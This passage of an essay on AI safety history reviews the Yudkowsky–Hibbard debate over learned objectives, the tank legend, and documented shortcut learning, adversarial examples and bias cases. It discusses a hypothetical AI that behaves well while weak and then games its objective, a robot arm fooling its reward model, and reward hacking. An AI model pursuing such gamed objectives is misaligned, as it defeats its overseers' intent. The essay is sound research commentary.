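Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, because the imagined AI was intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human being, a distinction that even simple networks could learn. He asked whether Yudkowsky meant that such systems would fail to be intelligent or fail to be friendly, and argued that they would be no threat if they were not intelligent.

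Hibbard's best argument was that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand one another, so a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the human consensus. It would not match every person in ambiguous cases, because people disagree about those, but almost everybody agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human. By then he had also given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 design, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, with those people's agreement as its reward, while another set learned how to make them happy. He did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever, so he could offer little more than a design that made it more likely.

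In his message of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied to the charge of contradiction by separating two abilities. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to check whether their pixels are identical. Classifying them the way someone wants requires information about what that person wants, which the pictures do not contain. He fully expected a superintelligence to be able to distinguish a molecular face from a human one. He also imagined the tank story in reverse. If the researchers had wanted to sort photographs by weather, and a slightly different algorithm had learned from the same 100 examples to detect tanks, they would have thought the network very stupid for missing the clouds. In his view, even a network the size of a planet would have made the original mistake if it had learned from the same photographs.

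In his message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky added an argument about timing. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, a few programmers' frowns will count for very little against a galaxy of smiles. He thought the 2004 design had the same problem, since an AI that seeks agreement could manufacture tiny loudspeakers that chirp approval.

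Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in the dispute over contradiction, because a system can represent a difference and still have an objective that ignores it. The claim about the planet-sized network is true only when the network has nothing but 100 photographs in which weather and tanks coincide, in which case its size does not help. A network that had first learned from millions of other pictures would generalize differently from those 100, and it might well learn to detect the tanks. Hibbard was therefore right that the failure of a primitive network trained on almost nothing is weak evidence about a learner with wide experience of people. But his remedy works only where a consensus exists and where asking people is the easiest way to obtain their agreement.

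Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took a position between them in the comments on the 2008 post. He agreed that a goal of maximising happy faces was too shallow to reflect what its designers meant. But he thought intelligence requires reliable deep abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. It might still fill the world with faces if that was its goal. Another commenter thought the smiley faces were a poor example and suggested an AI that leaves everyone profoundly content by drugging the water supply, which makes the AI look less stupid and keeps the disagreement about values.

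### Hidden contents and conveyed values

The danger in the tank story is that the network had learned a rule nobody knew about. If the researchers had been able to read the rule, they would have taken better photographs. Yudkowsky made a similar point about smiles in the message of 12 June. He wrote that if people do not understand how an AI classifies its training examples, it may be using a very different method from theirs, and the difference may appear only when its circumstances change drastically. This is the closest he came in the exchange to the unforeseen-contents warning.

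Yudkowsky's 2008 post puts more weight on communication, which he called "the real problem of Friendly AI". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no set of training examples can fully mark out. Reading the network's rule would help people notice a misunderstanding, but they would still not know where the boundary should go in cases they had never imagined.

His last example supposes that Hibbard succeeds and the AI's concept covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, with no hidden rule. The AI behaves well while it is weak, because it can only get smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it is strong enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them. This is specification gaming, as with the boat-racing agent, because the AI has learned the correct concept but been given the wrong objective.

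The argument therefore concerns both problems, and conveying values comes first. The warning about unforeseen contents is clearly general and about safety, but it relies on a parable that Yudkowsky suspected might be fiction rather than on a discovery. It is also limited to learned rules. Yudkowsky did not suggest here that training might produce an ability nobody asked for. In his account, designers introduce the wrong goal by using a classifier they do not fully understand as the AI's objective, whereas in the theory of Hubinger and colleagues the wrong goal arises by itself inside the network.

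### Where the story came from

*Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a 2011 LessWrong post, quotes the tank story from Yudkowsky's book chapter and asks whether this kind of problem had ever caused serious damage. Commenters offered a face-tracking camera reputed to be racist, emails lost to spam filters, and a dog that had learned to crash into a wall when its owner thought he was teaching it to roll over. One commenter recommended Torralba and Efros's new paper on dataset bias. Nobody gave an example of serious damage or found the origin of the story, though one commenter traced it back to 1992.

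Jeff Kaufman followed that lead in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). In 1992 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, had published an article that called the story a "legend". A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year told it in nearly the same words but didn't call it a legend. Neither gave a source. Kaufman thought somebody had probably made the story up to illustrate a common pitfall. He was suspicious because it lets listeners feel superior to experts, and because nobody had come forward to say what had really happened, though many people must have worked on such projects.

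*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, is the fullest investigation of the story. It collects dozens of versions, arranged by decade, which differ on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the photographs are taken from the ground, aircraft or satellites. In the Dreyfus article, the tanks stood in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud, the reverse of what Yudkowsky wrote. Blay Whitby, whose doubts about inscrutable software MIRI quoted in 2013, called the story an urban myth; in his version, the network measures the angle of morning and afternoon shadows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remembered two rolls of film that someone had developed differently. In a 2002 lecture, the story was about robot tanks in the Gulf War that did nothing on bright days and fired wildly on overcast ones, and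 one man recalled hearing it told about pigeons in 1984.

Branwen traces the story to a remark by Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who worked on machine vision in the early 1960s. Fredkin told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that it had started with him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker describe a network that could be trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin replied that the picture with tanks had obviously been made on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so perhaps the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone checked. In Branwen's reconstruction, people repeated this suggestion until they were telling it as fact, then invented details to explain how the Army found out.

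Branwen thinks the speaker was probably describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1962 and 1963 built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a correction. The researchers also processed their images in a way that removed differences in overall brightness.

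The case against the tank story as people usually tell it is very strong, but the evidence linking the story to Kanal and Randall is weaker. Fredkin remembered a random network that learned by training, whereas Kanal wrote that his group set its network's weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. Branwen writes in the introduction that the original researchers could not have run into the problem, but says in the detailed discussion only that it is unclear whether their method could have learned brightness.

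Neil Fraser, who retold the story in 1998, thought it illustrated the problem perfectly whether or not it was true. Branwen disagrees and would stop repeating it, arguing that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk and that a legend is not evidence of how common or serious dataset bias is. Researchers who develop ways to detect that bias need real examples to test them on. The story may also encourage complacency by making networks seem like toys whose failures are amusing and easy to diagnose.

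Fraser's defence works only for the logical point, because the number of possible concepts doesn't depend on whether the tank story is true. People usually tell the story to support a claim about what trained networks are actually like, which the defence doesn't cover. At least one retelling did lead to an experiment. Branwen reports that Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version in 2017 as a motive for building a tool that shows which parts of an image a network relies on. They tried it on a standard image classifier with a picture of a tank. Covering the tank's treads changed the classifier's output, but covering the sky made little difference to it.

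### Is dataset bias the smaller danger?

Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but thinks the tank story exaggerates it. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training images, and they usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures, so this particular failure has become unlikely. A classifier's performance falls but does not collapse when it moves to a new collection of images. In Torralba and Efros's study, for example, a car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% there and 36% on PASCAL. Branwen also argues that dataset bias tends to limit itself, because the mistakes a system makes in continuing use provide new examples for the next round of training.

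Branwen worries more about wrong objectives than about flawed algorithms or data. A faulty algorithm learns slowly or badly, but a wrong objective becomes more harmful as the algorithm improves, and better data will not correct it. Designers also think more often about where their data come from than about the consequences of a wrong answer.

The first part of this argument has held up less well than the second. A fall from 57% to 36% loses more than a third of the score, and a classifier can be far from useless and still be unfit for a hospital. Branwen also argued that if the problem were serious and common, people would have many real examples to give instead of a fifty-year-old fiction. Geirhos and colleagues provided many in 2020. Branwen's own page lists several, and the discoverers caught most of these before anyone relied on the system. That is encouraging, but the known cases are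 necessarily the ones that somebody caught. An insect classifier built by Thomas Dietterich's group had seemed surprisingly good until a map of the pixels it used showed that it was using bubbles in the preserving alcohol.

People can use a system's mistakes to correct it only if they notice them, label them properly and retrain the system. A clinic that sends a patient home after a false all-clear may not learn of the error for years. An employer whose program rejects good applicants never sees how well they would have done the job. This process fails altogether for the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, because it is already too powerful to correct when it makes its first serious mistake.

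The two dangers are also harder to separate than Branwen's ranking suggests. In Hibbard's proposal the learned classifier is the objective, so any flaw in the training pictures becomes a flaw in what the machine pursues. Branwen lists a similar, small-scale case in which a simulated robot arm was rewarded by a second network that had learned to predict human judgements. The arm moved to a point between the camera and its target, where it only looked as if it had arrived. The second network had learned a rule that fitted its training examples but failed when another system searched for ways to satisfy it. Branwen's order of priority is reasonable for fixed classifiers that people supervise closely, but where designers train the objective itself from examples, better data would be part of the solution.

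### The argument after GPT-4

In 2008 Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of building a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games have since learned to play chess well. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text and then from human ratings, also handle many of the concepts he used as examples of difficulty. Someone who asks one whether molecular smiley faces would be a good way to make people happy will get an explanation of why they wouldn't be.

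Matthew Barnett used this kind of evidence against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post about OpenAI's GPT-4. Barnett separates three possibilities. First, an AI may understand human values, meaning it could predict what people would say about them. Second, people may have an explicit function they can consult that judges how good or bad outcomes are, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Third, an AI may care about those values and act to promote them. Barnett accepts that MIRI never doubted the first and always expected the third to be hard. But Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers also expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 suggests it is not, because anyone can ask it an ethical question and usually get a sensible answer.

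Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom's objective left out many other things Mickey cared about. Soares then treated designing a good objective and making an AI pursue it as separate critical tasks.

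MIRI's researchers replied that the argument had never been about understanding. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that an AI could of course learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and observing some people, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately.

The older texts partly support this reply. The 2006 emails already distinguish between telling things apart and classifying them as people wish. In *The Value Loading Problem*, written in 2015, long before GPT-4, Yudkowsky used Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to argue that an agent's goals contain information that its picture of the world does not. The agent could have the opposite preferences no matter how well it understood people. He repeated the example of the molecular smiley faces and said that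 cognitive power alone would not prevent that outcome.

But *Magical Categories* also claimed that learning values from labelled examples would fail, and the reply is no defence of that claim. Yudkowsky wrote that a solution would have to go beyond induction from data that people have labelled. The 2008 post went further than Barnett's summary, which reduces the idea that human values are complex to little more than advice to let an AI learn them instead of writing them down by hand. Modern models learned their concepts from more than labels, since most of their training is on ordinary text, but this is still induction from human data, and they have learned the intended boundaries much better than the post would lead a reader to expect. The count of possible concepts remains correct, but it gave no information about how good a large network's inductive bias would be.

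Two parts of the argument survive. First, a model that gives sensible answers to the questions people think of asking might still fail if a powerful system searched for whatever scored highest on the model's judgements. The robot arm is a small example of how that could happen. Second, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would behave well until it became strong, so good behaviour in early systems does not refute him. This also makes his argument hard to test before the dangerous stage arrives.

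Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the values it can describe, and the MIRI researchers in his account saw no reason to believe that it does. Its answers to ethical questions cannot settle this, because a model that had only learned to predict what people approve of would give the same answers. Whether a model pursues a value or only represents it depends on the internal structure it developed in training, which neither side in this dispute had examined.

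## Documented shortcuts and adversarial examples

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers published several cases of neural networks using shortcuts that, unlike the tank story, included real data, test scores and an account of how someone found the fault. The most serious cases were in medicine.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a health-care project in the mid-1990s rejected its most accurate models. The project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing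 scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die. The rule held in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics that treatment.

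Nobody could read the neural networks, so nobody found the asthma rule in them. The 2015 paper says that the networks had "certainly" learned it too, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says only that they probably had. The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks, such as deleting asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead only with models that people could read. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but repairing it meant changing one weight.

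Caruana and colleagues infer from the discovery of one harmful rule that a trained network may contain others that nobody has identified, and they warn that these could endanger patients. They extend the worry to boosted trees, random forests and deep networks, all of which they consider too hard to interpret for easy use in health care. The warning came from medical machine learning rather than from AI safety, and safety writers seem to have made little use of it at the time.

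Later work supported the worry. The 2015 paper returns to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 facts about each, and 1,542 deaths. Its new model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death and g converts it to a scale on which separate effects add up. Each f_j is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, changes the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of factors. A doctor can look at every one of them. The model scored 0.858, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It had learned the asthma rule again. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, which the researchers suspected had the same cause. This doesn't prove that the networks of the 1990s contained those rules, but the patterns were there for them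 to learn.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under existing care. Asthmatics do well under that care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that read chest X-rays would work at hospitals whose images they had not been trained on. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

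A network that trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score can be higher than both because the hospital itself is a strong clue. Suppose a program ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let p be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other images that come from the NIH. A pneumonia image and an image without pneumonia are in the right order if they come from Mount Sinai and the NIH respectively, and they tie, which counts as half, if they come from the same hospital. So

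AUC = pq + ½ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q) / 2

In these data p is about 0.91 and q about 0.80, which gives roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind.

The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The token was not necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with near certainty. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one set of images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they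 looked through the images by hand.

None of this showed that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue. To test that, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
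|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the network did at those hospitals, but its scores in Indiana were lower than when the rates were equal. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is good evidence that the network exploited the difference in rates.

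Retellings tend to confuse the pneumonia detector with the separate network that identified hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on shortcuts, write that the detector identified hospitals almost perfectly without learning much about pneumonia. But the detector still scored 0.805 and 0.733 when ranking images from one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It had apparently learned something about the disease as well as the shortcut, though differences between departments may explain part of the Mount Sinai score.

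Zech and colleagues attributed the failure to differences in how hospitals produce images and which patients they treat. They mainly recommended testing such systems at many outside hospitals before use, but they also described a fault that those tests could miss. Images of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network might learn to look for the tube. This rule would work at every hospital but fail for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. People interested in AI risk had already heard of similar cases. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 report by Dan Piponi of a diagnostic network that used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which helped because hospitals specialise in different injuries.

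### Horses, huskies and insects

Researchers often call this kind of behaviour a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses, and people often wrongly describe it as a story about a deep network. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of object. One was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that combines hand-designed descriptions of small image patches into a summary of the whole picture, which a linear classifier then uses to make the decision. The two performed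 almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network.

To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers divided its score for an image, f(x), among the pixels, so that the shares R_p add up to the score:

Σ R_p = f(x)

The method works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much of its input each supplied. Colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heatmap. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues later added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier changed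 its answer from car to horse (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

The deep network ignored the tag, perhaps because it had already learned from the much larger and more varied ImageNet collection, but it had learned to treat plain blue strips at the border of an image as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the engineers had filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced such strips around aeroplanes. The researchers missed this shortcut when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it with a program that computes a heatmap for every image in a class, groups similar heatmaps, and presents the groups for people to judge. The program also found four strategies that the Fisher-vector classifier used to identify horses, based on different features: the horse and rider, the tag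 in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other surroundings of the sport.

In 2015 the group advised choosing a different model or extending the data until the tag stopped being useful. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a widely used benchmark, and the 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues concludes that ordinary test scores miss such behaviour, which casts doubt on much of the current use of machine learning. The paper warns of severe risks in medicine, and its supplementary material groups the horse tag with OpenAI's boat in the lagoon as "concrete problems on AI safety". It therefore also meets the test for an unforeseen-contents warning, although it has only a few sentences on safety. The group was working on interpretability before it cited safety research.

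The same passage includes a third example, a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, created this flaw on purpose, though many writers describe it as an accident. They wanted to test whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier, so they hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had mattered, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people find a shortcut, but it can't show how often shortcuts arise, since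 the researchers planted this one.

The same paper contains an accidental shortcut that would make a better example. Many researchers had trained programs to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a standard collection of newsgroup messages. One such program scored 94.0% on test messages but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects, because it relied on message headers and the names of frequent posters. Removing many of these clues lowered the test score to 88.6% but raised the website score to 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two programs by test score would have picked the one that did worse on websites.

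Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier also learned a shortcut by accident. His group kept specimens from 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, so they photographed different classes on different days, and the bubbles in the alcohol varied from day to day. The classifier relied on the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich told the story informally and gave no test scores, so it is weaker evidence than the published cases, but he was describing his own mistake. He blamed the experimental design and concluded that one should always randomise, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

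Branwen quoted the account in the essay on the tank story. Dietterich was close to safety research. In 2016, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he had given an address about making AI robust to "unknown unknowns", meaning aspects of the world that a system's models leave out.

### Shortcuts as distributional shift

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would classify most of these cases as distributional shift, which it attributes to poor data or an inadequate model, not to a wrong objective. This diagnosis suggests collecting better data and building systems that detect unfamiliar inputs, neither of which requires finding out what the system has learned.

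If Dietterich's students had photographed the insects in random order, the bubbles would have been useless as a clue, even if nobody had thought of them. Some training methods also work without anyone identifying the shortcut first. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Just Train Twice. Engineers train a simple model, which tends to learn the easiest rule, and then train a second model that gives more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. In the horse example, a first model that relied on the tag would fail on horse photographs without one, so the second would give those more weight. But the method needs training examples that contradict the shortcut, and Dietterich's photographs may have contained hardly any, because each class was photographed on its own days.

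Detecting unfamiliar inputs would help in only some cases. An X-ray from a new hospital is easy to recognise as new because networks can identify hospitals so well. A horse picture without a copyright tag is not unusual, because four-fifths of the horse pictures in the collection had none. The asthmatic patient would also look familiar. There is no shift to detect before the hospital starts using the model, because the shift comes when doctors act on its predictions and change the treatment.

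The asthma rule doesn't fit the scheme's diagnosis either. The rule was accurate, because asthmatics with pneumonia died less often. Better data of the same kind would have confirmed it, and correcting it would have required data from untreated asthmatics, which no ethical study could collect. The objective was arguably wrong, since the designers asked for the risk of death under normal care when they needed the risk without it. They discovered this mistake only because they could read the rules. Inspecting what a system has learned is the most direct safeguard against this kind of fault.

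### Adversarial examples

Shortcuts come to light when conditions change by accident. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), looked for failures deliberately. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label. In practice they minimised

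c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

where c sets how strongly the search prefers small changes, and x + r must still be a valid image. The search nearly always succeeded, and the changes were so small that people could not see them. A network trained on ImageNet labelled altered pictures of quite different things as ostriches. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some with a different architecture and some that had learned from different images, so they were not quirks of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

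Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Consider a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = ε m n

where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 input values, so a change too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known example, a network that had correctly recognised a panda became 99.3% confident that the altered picture showed a gibbon. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing on ordinary data and turns out to be a façade elsewhere.

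Safety researchers took up adversarial examples more readily than the shortcuts involving hospital X-rays or copyright tags. Amodei and colleagues mention adversarial examples under reward hacking. If a reward depends on an abstract concept, a neural network may have to judge whether the system has achieved it, and the system might learn to fool the network. OpenAI's post *Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats them mainly as a security problem. For example, an attacker could put stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. OpenAI recommended adversarial examples to researchers as a concrete safety problem that they could already work on. The post also draws the broader lesson that even simple algorithms can behave very differently from what their designers intended. This is close to a warning that networks may contain structure nobody planned,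 but the lesson is about behaviour and the remedies are defences against attack.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was more concerned with rare failures than with attackers. His *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018) considers a powerful system that behaves well on almost every input and disastrously on a few. It discusses three partial remedies: searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them, proving mathematically that certain failures cannot happen, and inspecting the system's internals. Branwen also found adversarial examples more worrying than dataset bias, because a network may work perfectly in all normal conditions and then fail completely on an input designed to make it fail.

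### Patterns that people cannot see

Until 2019 most of these writers thought of adversarial examples as a defect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they have learned something true. Their definitions cover a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average:

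E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst small change δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class with a change that people can't see. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using such features.

In the central experiment, the researchers took each training image, such as a photo of a dog, and chose a different label, such as "cat". They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

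The tiny adversarial changes contained patterns that help to identify what ordinary photographs show, although people cannot perceive those patterns. A new network trained on the changed images, with wrong labels chosen at random, scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes where guessing scores 10%. Normal training gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to give wrong answers on ordinary photographs. The network trained this way still scored 43.7%.

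In August 2019 *Distill* published a discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" by other researchers, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. Gabriel Goh checked whether visible features had leaked into the altered images and found some leakage in the version with random labels, but the stricter version held up well. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn a surprising amount from unaltered images with another model's mistaken labels, which suggests that the paper's experiment is one case of a more general way for one network to pass on what it has learned to another. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that researchers should worry less about attackers' tiny changes and more about networks' general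 tendency to rely on superficial patterns, which also makes them fail on blurred or noisy pictures.

These comments narrow the result but do not overturn its main claim, that some of the features networks use to classify images are real and predictive but invisible to people. Alignment researchers noticed the result, and that same month Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest for people working on the safety of advanced AI, headlined an issue with the question of "real but imperceptible features".

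In one respect, this work supports the unforeseen-contents argument better than any of the shortcut cases, because people could not have found the patterns by looking at the training images. Someone who looked through the horse photographs carefully enough could have found the copyright tag, and a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics could have predicted the asthma rule. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks will keep using patterns that people cannot see unless designers build human preferences into training. They added that an explanation that omits those patterns to make sense to people would misrepresent the model.

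"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a weaker warning about safety than the decision to reject the pneumonia networks. Non-robust features give correct answers in ordinary use and become dangerous mainly when somebody searches for inputs that exploit them. The paper focuses on robustness and interpretability, and leaves readers to work out the consequences for more powerful systems. The networks did the task they were trained for, using information their designers did not know was there, and the paper does not address unexpected abilities or goals.

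### "Shortcut learning" as a name

By 2020 researchers had described much the same failure under several names, including dataset bias, covariate shift, the Clever Hans effect and the tank legend. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these as "shortcut learning" and argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one problem. They found parallels outside computing, such as students who memorise facts for an exam without understanding them and rats that seemed to tell colours apart but were smelling the paint.

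The new term "shortcut" shifts attention from the data to the rule the model has learned, which raises the question of what other shortcuts it has learned. "Dataset bias" attributes the problem to how the photographs were collected, and "distributional shift" describes a difference between two sets of inputs. Geirhos and colleagues also adapted a maxim from animal psychology, advising researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance. This advice helps researchers avoid overestimating a system, but it doesn't help them notice abilities they have missed.

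Their practical recommendations were still mostly about testing. A good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct solution, and be hard for current models. Such a test can show that a network has not learned the intended rule, but someone must first think of the right difference to test.

Several years later, researchers had still not settled on terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that they seldom define Clever Hans behaviour formally, and equates it with shortcuts as the paper defines them. Liu and colleagues treat spurious correlation, a non-causal pattern in the training data that changes when the system is used, as one of three main causes of distributional shift. They complain that earlier writers connected such shifts with AI safety only through narrow cases or loose analogies, and they try to establish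 the connection mathematically. The safety issues they consider are security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research. Trustworthiness is the closest to the worry about unforeseen structure in networks, since it requires that people can verify whether a system meets their expectations.

The problem remained in 2025. Liu and colleagues link distributional shift to malfunctions in self-driving systems and errors in clinical systems, and report that large language models still produce inappropriate output under such shifts despite substantial work on alignment.

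## Learned social bias and its separation from accident research

Safety writers imagined a biased learning system several years before researchers documented the best-known real ones. A chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which circulated in draft in 2011 and came out in 2014, opens with a bank that uses a trained program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program is never given an applicant's race. But the program's approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

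Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the program is a neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it judges applicants by race. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Hiding race from the program does not prevent this bias when another input carries much the same information. Suppose that 80 of 100 black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants grew up in one district, and the rest grew up elsewhere. A program that rejects everyone from that district and approves everyone else will approve 20% of the black applicants and 80% of the white ones without any record of race.

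The example contains much of what would make a warning about systems with contents their designers did not foresee. The designers took a precaution that failed, and the chapter generalises from this that an algorithm that takes over work with a social side inherits the social requirements of that work, so people must be able to inspect it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought something of the kind might be happening as they wrote, but they did not cite a documented discovery.

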